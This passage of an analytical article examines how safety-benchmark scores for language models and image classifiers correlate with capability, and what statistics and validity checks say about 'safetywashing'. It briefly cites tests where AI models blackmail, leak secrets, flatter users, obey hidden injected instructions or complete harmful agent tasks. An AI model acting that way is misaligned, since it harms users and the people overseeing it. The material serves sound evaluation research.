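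IFEval shows the opposite pattern, with scores that are almost unrelated to capability among base models but rise with it among chat models. It consists of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Base models haven't learned to treat a prompt as an instruction, so their scores depend little on how capable they are. Tuning teaches all the models to follow instructions, and the more capable ones then do it better. A developer could therefore raise its IFEval score by building a more capable chat model, even though the base-model result suggests otherwise.

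The MACHIAVELLI result is harder to interpret because the direction of the score is unclear. If the team scored both kinds of model in the same direction, though, tuning changed the correlation with capability from almost zero to moderately strong. With only 26 or 27 models in each panel, the change for IFEval could be due to chance, but the changes for MACHIAVELLI violations and human jailbreaks are less likely to be due to chance.

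A panel of only chat models still mixes several training recipes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined the effect of adversarial training separately. Without safety training, larger language models were only sometimes more robust to attacks. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples and often coped better with a new kind of attack. The correlation between robustness and capability could therefore rise once most developers adopt adversarial training, even if the benchmark stays the same.

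Ren and colleagues advise researchers to reassess safety benchmarks regularly as new training techniques come into use. They also suggest that if a widely adopted technique makes robustness improve with capability, researchers can move on to other problems.

### Image classifiers trained against attacks

The best example of a training recipe affecting a result is in the vision part of the 2024 study, where resistance to PGD, an attack that makes tiny changes to an image, correlated at −0.418 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

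Ren and colleagues used classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. For images, this means altering each training picture slightly, in the way most likely to fool the classifier, and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. Engineers choose the attack strength, which is the largest alteration they allow. The appendix lists 64 classifiers (the main text gives 63):

| Classifiers | Number |
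|---|---|
| ResNet-50 at 15 settings, from no attack to strong attacks | 15 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 at 14 attack strengths | 14 |
| ResNet-18 at 14 attack strengths | 14 |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 at 9 attack strengths | 9 |
| Twelve other networks, each at one attack strength | 12 |

Of the 64 entries, 52 are versions of four similar networks, and the versions of each network differ only in their adversarial training setup.

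Training image classifiers against stronger attacks is known to lower their accuracy on unaltered images. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which supplied most of these classifiers, reported 75.8% accuracy on unaltered images for a normally trained ResNet-50 and 56.1% for the version trained against the strongest attacks of one type. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), all four architectures were 7 to 16 points less accurate on unaltered images when trained against the strongest attacks than when trained normally. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that the trade-off must occur in a simple mathematical setting. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and still found a substantial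 loss of accuracy.

As attack strength varies, one network's versions therefore rank in roughly opposite orders on accuracy and robustness, so the correlation within that network will be strongly negative. This trade-off appears four times among the 52 entries. The negative correlation comes from varying the attack strength, so it doesn't answer the safetywashing question of what happens when engineers build a better classifier.

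When engineers keep the recipe fixed and enlarge the network, accuracy and robustness often rise together:

| Comparison under the same training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | 92.1% | 43.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (larger), on CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 48.3% |
| Swin-S, on ImageNet | 73.4% | 46.8% |
| Swin-B (larger), on ImageNet | 75.1% | 47.4% |

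The CIFAR-10 figures come from *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) and the ImageNet figures from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022). Two pairs can't establish a general rule, but a larger comparison agrees with them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) tested 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in training data reduced it by 3.2%. Zimmerli concludes that data quality, architecture and training objective mattered more than scale. Unlike PGD, the attacks in that study didn't use the classifier's internal workings.

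Ren and colleagues contrast the correlation of −0.418 for PGD with the correlation of 0.979 for ImageNet-A, but they computed the ImageNet-A figure from classifiers without adversarial training. The two correlations therefore come from different models as well as different tests, and some of the gap is probably due to the models. Resistance to PGD may still be hard to improve through ordinary scaling, and it may well be a good safety measure, but −0.418 is weak evidence for either claim.

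### Correcting for related models

The most common remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole families instead of individual models. Desai and colleagues use it for their 53 models from 31 families. They draw 31 families at random, allowing repeats, include every model from each family drawn, and recompute the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times gives a confidence interval that accounts for the similarity between models in the same family.

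Wang and colleagues do the same with developers, and the intervals are wide. The capability-adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is +0.72, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. For AgentHarm and success on customer-service tasks, it is −0.23, with an interval from −0.79 to +0.23.

The cluster bootstrap widens the interval but doesn't correct the estimate, so the −0.8 in the invented example would stay −0.8. It also works badly with few or very unequal groups. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, describes American data with 765 groups whose sizes differed so much that they were equivalent to only about a tenth as many. By a simple measure based on group sizes, the eight developers of the 2024 chat models are equivalent to 5.6 developers of equal size. About a third of resamples of those developers would contain no Qwen1.5 models, while others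 would contain all eight Qwen1.5 models two or three times.

Another remedy is to leave out one developer at a time and check whether the result holds. In Wang and colleagues' data, the correlation between R-Judge's balanced accuracy and MMLU stays between +0.66 and +0.82 whichever developer they drop. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent robustness ranges from +0.03 to +0.48, so its size depends heavily on which developers are in the panel. This check is easy to understand, but it can't detect similarities between models from different developers, for example because they trained on the same public data.

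Leaving out a large family can also narrow the panel's spread of capability. Without Qwen1.5, the 2024 chat panel would lose its two weakest models, and the standard deviation of its capability scores would fall from about 3.0 to 2.5. That alone should lower a correlation of 0.80 to about 0.75, so a small drop wouldn't show that the result depended on anything particular to Qwen1.5.

Correlations within each family address the developer's question directly, but most families are too small for this. A regression can pool them by giving each family its own starting level and all families the same slope:

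safety = family level + slope × capability + error

In the invented example, the fitted levels are +6 for family A, 0 for B and −6 for C, and the slope is +1, so the regression recovers the relationship within families. For the 2024 chat panel, the regression would have to estimate eight levels and a slope from only 26 models. DBRX, the only model from its developer, would contribute nothing to the slope estimate. It is also doubtful that all families share one slope, because the correlations differ so much between Anthropic's models and Mistral's.

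Models can be related to different degrees, but family levels treat any two models as either related or unrelated. Llama-3 8B probably has more in common with Llama-3 70B than with Llama-2 7B, though all three are Meta models. Linguists have the same problem when they compare languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that family-level effects capture only part of the dependence between related languages, and that researchers therefore increasingly use family trees, which show how recently two languages diverged.

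#### Family trees inferred from outputs

Developers often don't document how their models are related. A model may have learned from another company's model, for example, in which case the developers' names won't reveal the connection. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow a method from genetics to infer relationships from what models write:

1. Take 128 fragments of text from recent benchmarks on mathematics or code, each cut off partway.
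2. Have every model continue each fragment 32 times, and record the first four characters of each continuation.
3. For each pair of models, compute a similarity between 0 and 1 from how often they produce the same continuations. The distance between them is the negative logarithm of the similarity.
4. Use neighbour joining, a standard algorithm in genetics, to turn the distances into a tree.

The method takes 4,096 short queries per model, about a tenth as many tokens as running MMLU. The team applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models. The tree had the correct structure for five Mistral models whose history is known.

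A researcher could put these similarities into a regression in place of family labels, so that two closely related models count for less than two distantly related ones. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that a PhyloLM tree has no root and puts the known models only at the ends of its branches, so it can't show which model developed from which. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to build trees, using a compact mathematical description of each model's behaviour.

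A more serious problem for capability correlations is that the distances between models predict benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues showed this for tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, leaving out one model family at a time so that close relatives couldn't make the prediction too easy. If models of similar ability write similar continuations, adjusting for similarity will remove some of the capability differences the researcher wants to study.

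A panel with small and large models from many developers avoids some of these difficulties because it lets researchers separate the effect of scale from the effect of the developer. For the image classifiers, researchers could train networks of many sizes at the same attack strength and repeat the comparison at other strengths.

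## What a high, low or negative correlation allows one to conclude

A capability correlation describes how one set of models ranked on a few tests. People usually want to draw broader conclusions from it, such as whether the next model will be safer or whether a company deserves credit for a better score. Those conclusions need extra assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

### The argument of the 2024 study

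Ren and colleagues use their correlations to argue about how companies should report safety scores and which problems researchers should work on. Their argument has five steps:

1. Across the models tested, the safety score rises with general capability.
2. Capability will keep rising, because developers keep using more compute.
3. The safety score will therefore rise even if nobody works on safety.
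4. A developer that presents the rise as progress on safety is misleading people.
5. Safety researchers should work on problems that more capable models won't solve by themselves.

The argument draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that computing power keeps becoming more available, and that methods designed for a fixed amount of it eventually lose to methods that can use more. Ren and colleagues infer that safety researchers shouldn't spend time on flaws that scaling will remove.

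*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the paper, adds a reason for urgency. If AI systems start to automate AI research, safety researchers may get only a small share of the compute, and they shouldn't waste it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent. The post limits this argument to "hill-climbing" benchmarks, whose scores researchers try to raise, and excludes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some threshold of capability.

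### Which capability is rising

The argument treats capability as one quantity, but a developer can improve a model's mathematics more than its knowledge. In an appendix to the conference paper, Ren and colleagues split their capability battery into three parts and correlated the safety benchmarks with each part. These are some of the results:

| Safety benchmark | Mathematics (2 tests) | Knowledge (3 tests) | Common sense (7 tests) |
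|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| ETHICS | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.31 | -0.02 | 0.36 |
| Sycophancy | -0.67 | -0.69 | -0.58 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | -0.65 | -0.96 | -0.77 |

AdvGLUE counts as open to safetywashing when capability is measured by the knowledge score, but its correlation with the mathematics score falls below the 40% limit. A developer that mainly improves its models' mathematics may therefore see a smaller incidental gain on AdvGLUE than the overall correlation suggests. Some of the difference is probably noise, since a score based on two tests is less reliable than one based on seven.

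A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that safety scores rise much as capability increases. In a comment on the forum post, nostalgebraist pointed out that the slope of a fitted line equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the safety scores and divided by the spread of the capability scores. Given the correlation, the slope adds only information about spread, so nostalgebraist suggested reporting the spread directly. adamk, one of the paper's authors, agreed that this was more natural. If safety scores barely differ between weak and strong models, a technique that improves safety will usually stand out, because capability gains change the scores little.

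### Beyond the models tested

We can't directly check whether a correlation among 2024 models will hold for future models, and adamk and colleagues think these correlations change as models improve. They say in a footnote that accuracy on TruthfulQA seemed to follow scale less closely among weaker models than among the ones they tested. They expect a similar change in how sycophancy relates to scale, which would mean that larger models eventually flatter less.

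Correlations can also shift because developers change their practices. A commenter called shash42 gave the example of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. If developers start removing such knowledge from their most capable models, the correlation between capability and safety on WMDP will become positive.

adamk replied that the team doesn't claim that its correlations will persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. adamk described them as "a practical starting point" for working out which safety problems will survive scaling, and quoted the paper's advice to reassess benchmarks regularly as training techniques change. This is a reasonable defence of the measurement, but it weakens the argument. The third step now says only that the score will probably rise for as long as developers train models in much the same way.

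Even if scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, they may not rise far enough. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in the conference paper that some properties with a high capability correlation will still need separate work. One example is R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe agent records. Balanced accuracy on it correlates with MMLU at 0.71, but the best of the 18 models in the main comparison by Wang and colleagues scored 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5. A company that relied on that model to watch its agents would get about one record in seven wrong, given equal numbers of safe and unsafe records.

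### Safety training as the hidden cause

shash42's main objection was that more capable models tend to come out later, after more safety research, so their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to be safe. Developers with more compute may also have larger safety teams. Either would produce a high correlation even if capability itself did nothing for safety.

Base models provide a partial check on whether safety tuning causes a benchmark's correlation with capability, because developers haven't yet tuned them to behave safely. Ren and colleagues report that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has a capability correlation of 0.697 among base models and 0.812 among chat models. The correlations for ETHICS are also high in both groups. Safety tuning therefore can't be the main source of these correlations, although it may strengthen them.

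The objection seems right for another test in the conference paper. The MITRE part of CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, measures whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks. Its capability correlation is -0.25 among base models and +0.55 among chat models, according to Ren and colleagues. More capable chat models refuse more often, but only because developers have trained them to refuse. If a developer took the +0.55 as a sign that scale solves the problem and cut back on refusal training, the refusals and the correlation would probably disappear.

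Ren and colleagues would count the +0.55 correlation as a success for tuning. They point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's ratings of its replies, made larger models less toxic, which had been hard to achieve with pre-training and basic instruction tuning. They sort safety problems into those that improve with scale (such as truthfulness), those that improve with tuning (such as malicious use) and those that scaling doesn't solve (such as sycophancy). They recommend that new benchmarks have a low correlation with capability and that new safety techniques raise that correlation.

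These two recommendations are consistent, but they make a high correlation ambiguous. The benchmark may have only ever measured general capability, or it may measure a real safety problem for which developers have adopted a technique that works better on more capable models. Only the first is a reason to distrust the benchmark.

adamk's answer is that the method makes most sense when all the models come from the same class, meaning that their developers used the same mix of training techniques, or even from the same family. The image classifiers support this. In the 2024 preprint, mixing many strengths of adversarial training produced a negative correlation between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack. In the conference paper, the team kept only classifiers trained at the two strongest settings of one type of attack, and found a strong positive correlation. Classifiers without adversarial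 training all did badly under attack, however accurate they were on ordinary images. Building a better classifier helps with robustness, then, provided that the developer also does the adversarial training.

### Picking models to get the desired answer

shash42 also warned that researchers could lower a benchmark's capability correlation by choosing the right models. An invented example shows how little this takes. Six models rank in the same order on capability and on a safety test, so the correlation is 1. A researcher then adds two small models, weaker than all the others, whose developer gave them very thorough safety training. They take the top two places on the safety test.

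The two new models have capability ranks 1 and 2 and safety ranks 7 and 8. Each of the original models now ranks two places higher on capability than on safety. The squared differences add up to 36 + 36 + 6 × 4 = 96, and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 96) / (8 × 63) ≈ −0.14

Adding two models has turned a perfect correlation slightly negative, and the designer could now present the benchmark as independent of capability. This can happen unintentionally, since a team that works on small, carefully tuned models will naturally include them. Publishing a list of models chosen before anyone sees the safety scores would make it harder to shift the correlation this way.

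### When a rising score misleads

Suppose a new model gives fewer false answers than the last one only because it knows more. Its developer could say that it makes fewer factual errors, which would be true and useful to customers. It would be false to say that safety work had made the model more truthful. The claim that the model is safer would be unsupported, because the same gain in knowledge may make it more dangerous in other ways.

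Ren and colleagues point out that greater capability doesn't improve every property of a model, though people often assume it does. Models that do better on TruthfulQA also know more about weapons and cyberattacks, so the overall risk can rise while some safety scores improve. Ren and colleagues propose aiming for "differential" safety progress, meaning an improvement in a model's safety out of proportion to its other improvements.

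Using a benchmark with a high capability correlation is therefore safetywashing only when a developer takes credit for safety work that the score doesn't reflect. A hospital, for example, may want to know how often a model repeats medical myths, whatever the reason for the score.

The final step, about where to direct research, needs the most extra assumptions. Scaling may eventually solve a problem, but people use today's models in the meantime. The correlation also doesn't measure how serious a problem is or whether researchers can make progress on it. In the conference paper, Ren and colleagues write that their findings shouldn't discourage research in areas where safety and capability are correlated. They also say that measuring such properties remains worthwhile, for instance to see which dangerous capabilities arrive with scale.

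### Rival explanations of a high correlation

A high correlation is compatible with at least five explanations, and each would call for a different response. They can be true together.

| Explanation | How it produces the correlation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The same trait under two names | Both tests measure how well a model answers questions | Whether the safety test predicts any safe behaviour that capability doesn't |
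| Capability causes the safety property | A model that reasons better notices more often that an action would hurt someone | Models of several sizes, all trained with one recipe |
| A common cause | Developers with more compute also do more safety training | Copies of one model with and without safety training |
| Shared format | Both tests are multiple choice | The same questions in two formats |
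| Leaked answers | Larger models have memorised more of the test | New questions, written after the models finished training |

The last explanation comes from Ren and colleagues, who mention leaked training data as a possible reason why TruthfulQA follows capability.

The size of the correlation isn't enough to tell the first two explanations apart. If the safety test were another capability test, its correlation with the capability score would be about 0.8, as it is for ordinary capability tests. But a test of a separate property that depends strongly on capability could also have a correlation of about 0.8.

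Researchers could test whether avoiding popular misconceptions is separate from general capability by trying to fine-tune a model so that it repeats such misconceptions while its exam scores stay the same. If they succeed, avoiding misconceptions is a separate property, even if capability normally improves it. If every attempt also lowers the exam scores, the "jangle" explanation, that one trait goes by two names, becomes more likely.

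Ren and colleagues call GPQA and QuALITY a "construct redundancy" because both add little to what capability tests already measure. This is fair when someone reports a model's accuracy on them as a safety result, but less fair to the scalable oversight experiments that researchers wanted these questions for. Those experiments typically test whether a person who can't answer a GPQA question can get the right answer with help from an unreliable model. The result that matters is the person's success, which the correlation between GPQA and MMLU across models doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues reply that in practice the methods developed this way mostly aim to improve question answering.

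Validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. Wang and colleagues make this point, following the educational researcher Michael Kane. For example, the same GPQA questions can be a poor safety metric and a good testbed for oversight.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long faced this problem. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks for a new test. Convergent validity means the test agrees with other tests of the same trait, and discriminant validity means it agrees less with tests of different traits.

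Campbell and Fiske also realised that two tests can agree because they share a method, such as a questionnaire. They therefore recommended measuring several traits, each with several methods, and comparing all the correlations. An invented example has two traits, honesty and knowledge, and two methods, multiple choice and written answers. A researcher wants to know whether a multiple-choice honesty test is any good:

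| The honesty test correlates with | What the two tests share | A good result | A bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty in written answers | Trait | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Knowledge in multiple choice | Method | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Knowledge in written answers | Neither | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The result is good if scores depend more on the trait being tested than on the test method. It is bad if a supposed honesty test correlates more strongly with a knowledge test in the same format than with another honesty test.

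A high correlation with capability is a warning only about discriminant validity. It doesn't show whether the safety test agrees with other measures of the same safety property. A test could be unrelated to capability and also unrelated to every other test of the property it is meant to measure.

Desai and colleagues faced two difficulties in adapting the method to AI benchmarks. Benchmark designers often don't define the concept they are measuring, so weak agreement between two tests may only mean that the designers had different concepts in mind. There are also few, if any, validated safety benchmarks to compare a new one with. The team therefore compared groups of benchmarks instead of checking each one against a standard.

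Their safety benchmarks often failed the convergent check, because tests of refusal, bias and "safety detection" (recognising unsafe content) frequently had correlations near or below zero with other tests of the same concept. The team doesn't conclude that these tests are badly made. The Apgar score for newborn babies adds up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, which needn't correlate for the total to be useful. Bias may be similar, because a model can be unfair in one way and not in another. In that case an average of bias tests may still be informative, but no single test can substitute for the rest.

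### What AgentHarm shares with a jailbreak test

The best example of convergent evidence for a safety benchmark comes from Wang and colleagues, who found a capability-adjusted correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and their jailbreak test across 19 models. The two tests work differently. Agents in AgentHarm use tools to carry out a task, while models in the jailbreak test only write a reply. Shuffling the data at random gave a correlation that strong only about once in 2,000 tries.

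Models that resist jailbreaks also tend to complete less of a harmful task, and differences in exam knowledge don't explain this. Adjusting for capability probably made little difference here, since capability was almost unrelated to either test in this panel.

The other correlations show how specific this agreement is:

| Safety score, adjusted for capability | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail or leaks | Completing ordinary tasks |
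|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm safety | +0.72 | +0.13 | -0.23 |
| InjecAgent robustness | +0.21 | +0.28 | +0.16 |
| R-Judge specificity | -0.11 | +0.37 | -0.09 |

AgentHarm scores reveal a good deal about jailbreaks but very little about blackmail and leaks. A company that picked the best model on AgentHarm would have no particular reason to expect that model to keep the company's secrets.

The evidence has several weak points. When the team resampled developers, the interval for the correlation of +0.72 was wide, though it stayed above zero. The interval for the 0.59 gap between +0.72 and +0.13 starts at exactly zero. Two models with jailbreak scores had no AgentHarm scores because they couldn't complete its tool calls. The team tried every possible pair of scores for them, and the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. However, if both had scored a very safe 0.90, the interval would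 have run from -0.22 to +0.90. Both tests use OpenAI language models as graders, so some of the agreement could come from the shared method. This is less likely because a different grader for the jailbreak test gave nearly the same scores.

Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues treat the +0.72 correlation between them as convergent evidence about compliance, not about general safety. This seems right, though most safety benchmarks have even less evidence to support them.

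### Why a low correlation does not certify a test

Ren and colleagues say that a low capability correlation doesn't necessarily indicate a benchmark's quality, and that their results for bias tests don't validate those tests. A test that scored models by tossing coins would be worthless, yet its correlation would be about zero, so it would satisfy the advice to design benchmarks that don't follow capability.

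Real benchmarks contain some of the same randomness. Psychologists describe it by a test's reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. If two versions of a test with different questions rank the models almost identically, reliability is close to 1. Noise in either test weakens the correlation between them, and Spearman published a formula for this in 1904:

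observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose that a safety property really does follow capability, with a correlation of 0.8. The capability score combines many tests and has a reliability of 0.95. The safety test is noisy, with a reliability of 0.25. The researcher will observe, on average,

0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39

This falls just under the 40% limit, so a benchmark that measures something closely tied to capability would pass as distinct from it.

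A reliability of 0.25 can easily occur when models score alike. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions where every model gets about half right, luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, the variance of true scores is 8.4 and the variance from luck is 25, so reliability is 8.4/33.4, or 0.25. With 1,000 questions, the variance from luck falls to 2.5, reliability rises to 0.77, and the expected correlation becomes 0.68. Adding more questions of the same kind would therefore make the test look closely related to capability instead of independent of it.

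A researcher can estimate a test's reliability by splitting its questions in half and correlating the two sets of scores. In the blackmail and leaking scenarios that Wang and colleagues used, the halves correlated at 0.70, which gives a reliability of about 0.82 for the whole test under the standard formula, 2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.70). If their capability score has a reliability of 0.95, correcting for noise changes their correlation from -0.44 to about -0.50. Noise therefore matters little here, and much less than the small number of models.

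A low correlation can have causes other than noise. Ren and colleagues mention datasets too small to detect gradual progress and datasets that measure something else entirely. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical, epistemic and sociotechnical shortcomings. A benchmark can have any of these problems and still show no relationship with capability.

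A Spearman correlation can also be low despite a strong relationship, if that relationship changes direction. Suppose seven models, from least to most capable, score 90, 70, 50, 40, 50, 70 and 90 on a test of harmful behaviour, where higher is safer. The weakest models are not capable enough to do harm, the middle ones can do harm and don't refuse, and the strongest ones refuse. The correlation is exactly zero, although capability determines every score. A plot would show the pattern, so it is worth publishing one alongside the correlation.

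### Negative correlations

A negative correlation can mean that models become less safe as they become more capable, which is a fair reading of the sycophancy result in the 2024 study. But on WMDP the capability is itself the hazard, and on some behavioural tests weak models look safe only because they lack the skill to do harm. The correlation may also be negative because the score was oriented the wrong way, as seems to have happened in one version of the MACHIAVELLI results.

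A strong negative correlation is also a problem for discriminant validity. Ren and colleagues found, for example, that WMDP correlates with their knowledge score at between -0.93 and -0.96 in its three subjects, and very few capability tests correlate so strongly with each other. Someone who knows a model's exam score learns almost nothing new from a safety score that is nearly its reverse, so Desai and colleagues ignore the sign of the correlation when they check whether two benchmarks measure different things.

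The explanations for a high positive correlation apply to negative ones too. In the case of sycophancy, chat tuning can't be the main cause, because the correlation is almost as strong among base models as among chat models. It may still contribute, since people may give better ratings to replies that agree with them. Noise also pulls negative correlations towards zero, which can make a serious problem look mild. With the reliabilities in the example above, a true correlation of -0.8 would appear as -0.39.

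Negative correlations may not last. Ren and colleagues note that some researchers collected tasks on which larger models did worse, while others countered that this "inverse scaling" can become U-shaped, with the largest models improving again. Ren and colleagues assume the same sort of reversal in their forecast for sycophancy.

### Three decisions

A correlation can matter a great deal for one decision and hardly at all for another. Either way, the researcher should first check that the test is reliable and the models are suitable.

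| Correlation | Choosing a model | Claiming progress | Choosing research |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The safety ranking adds little to a capability ranking, but the score itself may still matter | Credit only the gain beyond what capability predicts | Check whether scale will be enough, and whether the link depends on safety training |
| Low | The safety score may add new information | Capability is unlikely to explain a gain, but noise might | A good candidate, if the problem is serious |
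| Negative | Expect the strongest candidates to do worse, and test them | Holding the score steady can be progress | A strong candidate, unless weak models only look safe |

#### Choosing a model

A buyer usually compares a few models of similar capability, so the correlation across a wide panel is less useful than the candidates' actual scores on a relevant test. Four models from the audit by Wang and colleagues had GPQA scores within four points of one another. Higher is safer in the two right-hand columns:

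| Model | GPQA | Resisting hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 49.1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Nova-Pro | 46.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

These are older models, but the choice would look similar today. Hidden instructions are the main danger for an assistant that reads emails from strangers, so GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen-2.5-72B would be the better choice there. For a public service that malicious users can reach, Nova-Pro looks better. Knowing the models' capability doesn't help with either choice, and averaging the two safety scores wouldn't either.

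#### Claiming progress

A developer that wants credit for safety work needs to show a larger gain than capability predicts. Suppose a safety score rises by 3 points for each unit of capability across many models. A new model is 2 units more capable than the old one and scores 8 points higher. Capability accounts for about 6 of those points, which leaves 2 for safety work. If models typically fall 4 points above or below the trend, those 2 points could easily be chance.

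When the correlation is negative, the same reasoning can count a falling score as progress. If scores drop 5 points per unit of capability, a new model that is two units more capable than its predecessor should score 10 points lower. If it scores only 3 points lower, its developer has beaten the trend by 7 points. The model is still more hazardous than its predecessor, and an honest report would include both facts.

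This method measures a trend across different models, which does not show how a given safety technique affects capability. A developer also needs to test a model's capability before and after applying the technique, which gives stronger evidence. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers already do this in some fields, such as the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

#### Choosing research

The correlation is most useful to researchers for deciding what to check next. If a property correlates strongly with capability, they should check whether the correlation also holds among base models or within single model families, and whether the best current models are already good enough. If it doesn't, they should check the test's reliability before concluding that scaling leaves the problem unsolved. The best candidates for such unsolved problems are those like sycophancy, where the 2024 correlation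 was strongly negative for base models, chat models and all three types of capability.

Measuring this need not take much compute. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of processor time on their 53 models and published every answer and score. The designer of a new benchmark can run it on some of those models and compare the results with 56 existing benchmarks without rerunning those benchmarks.
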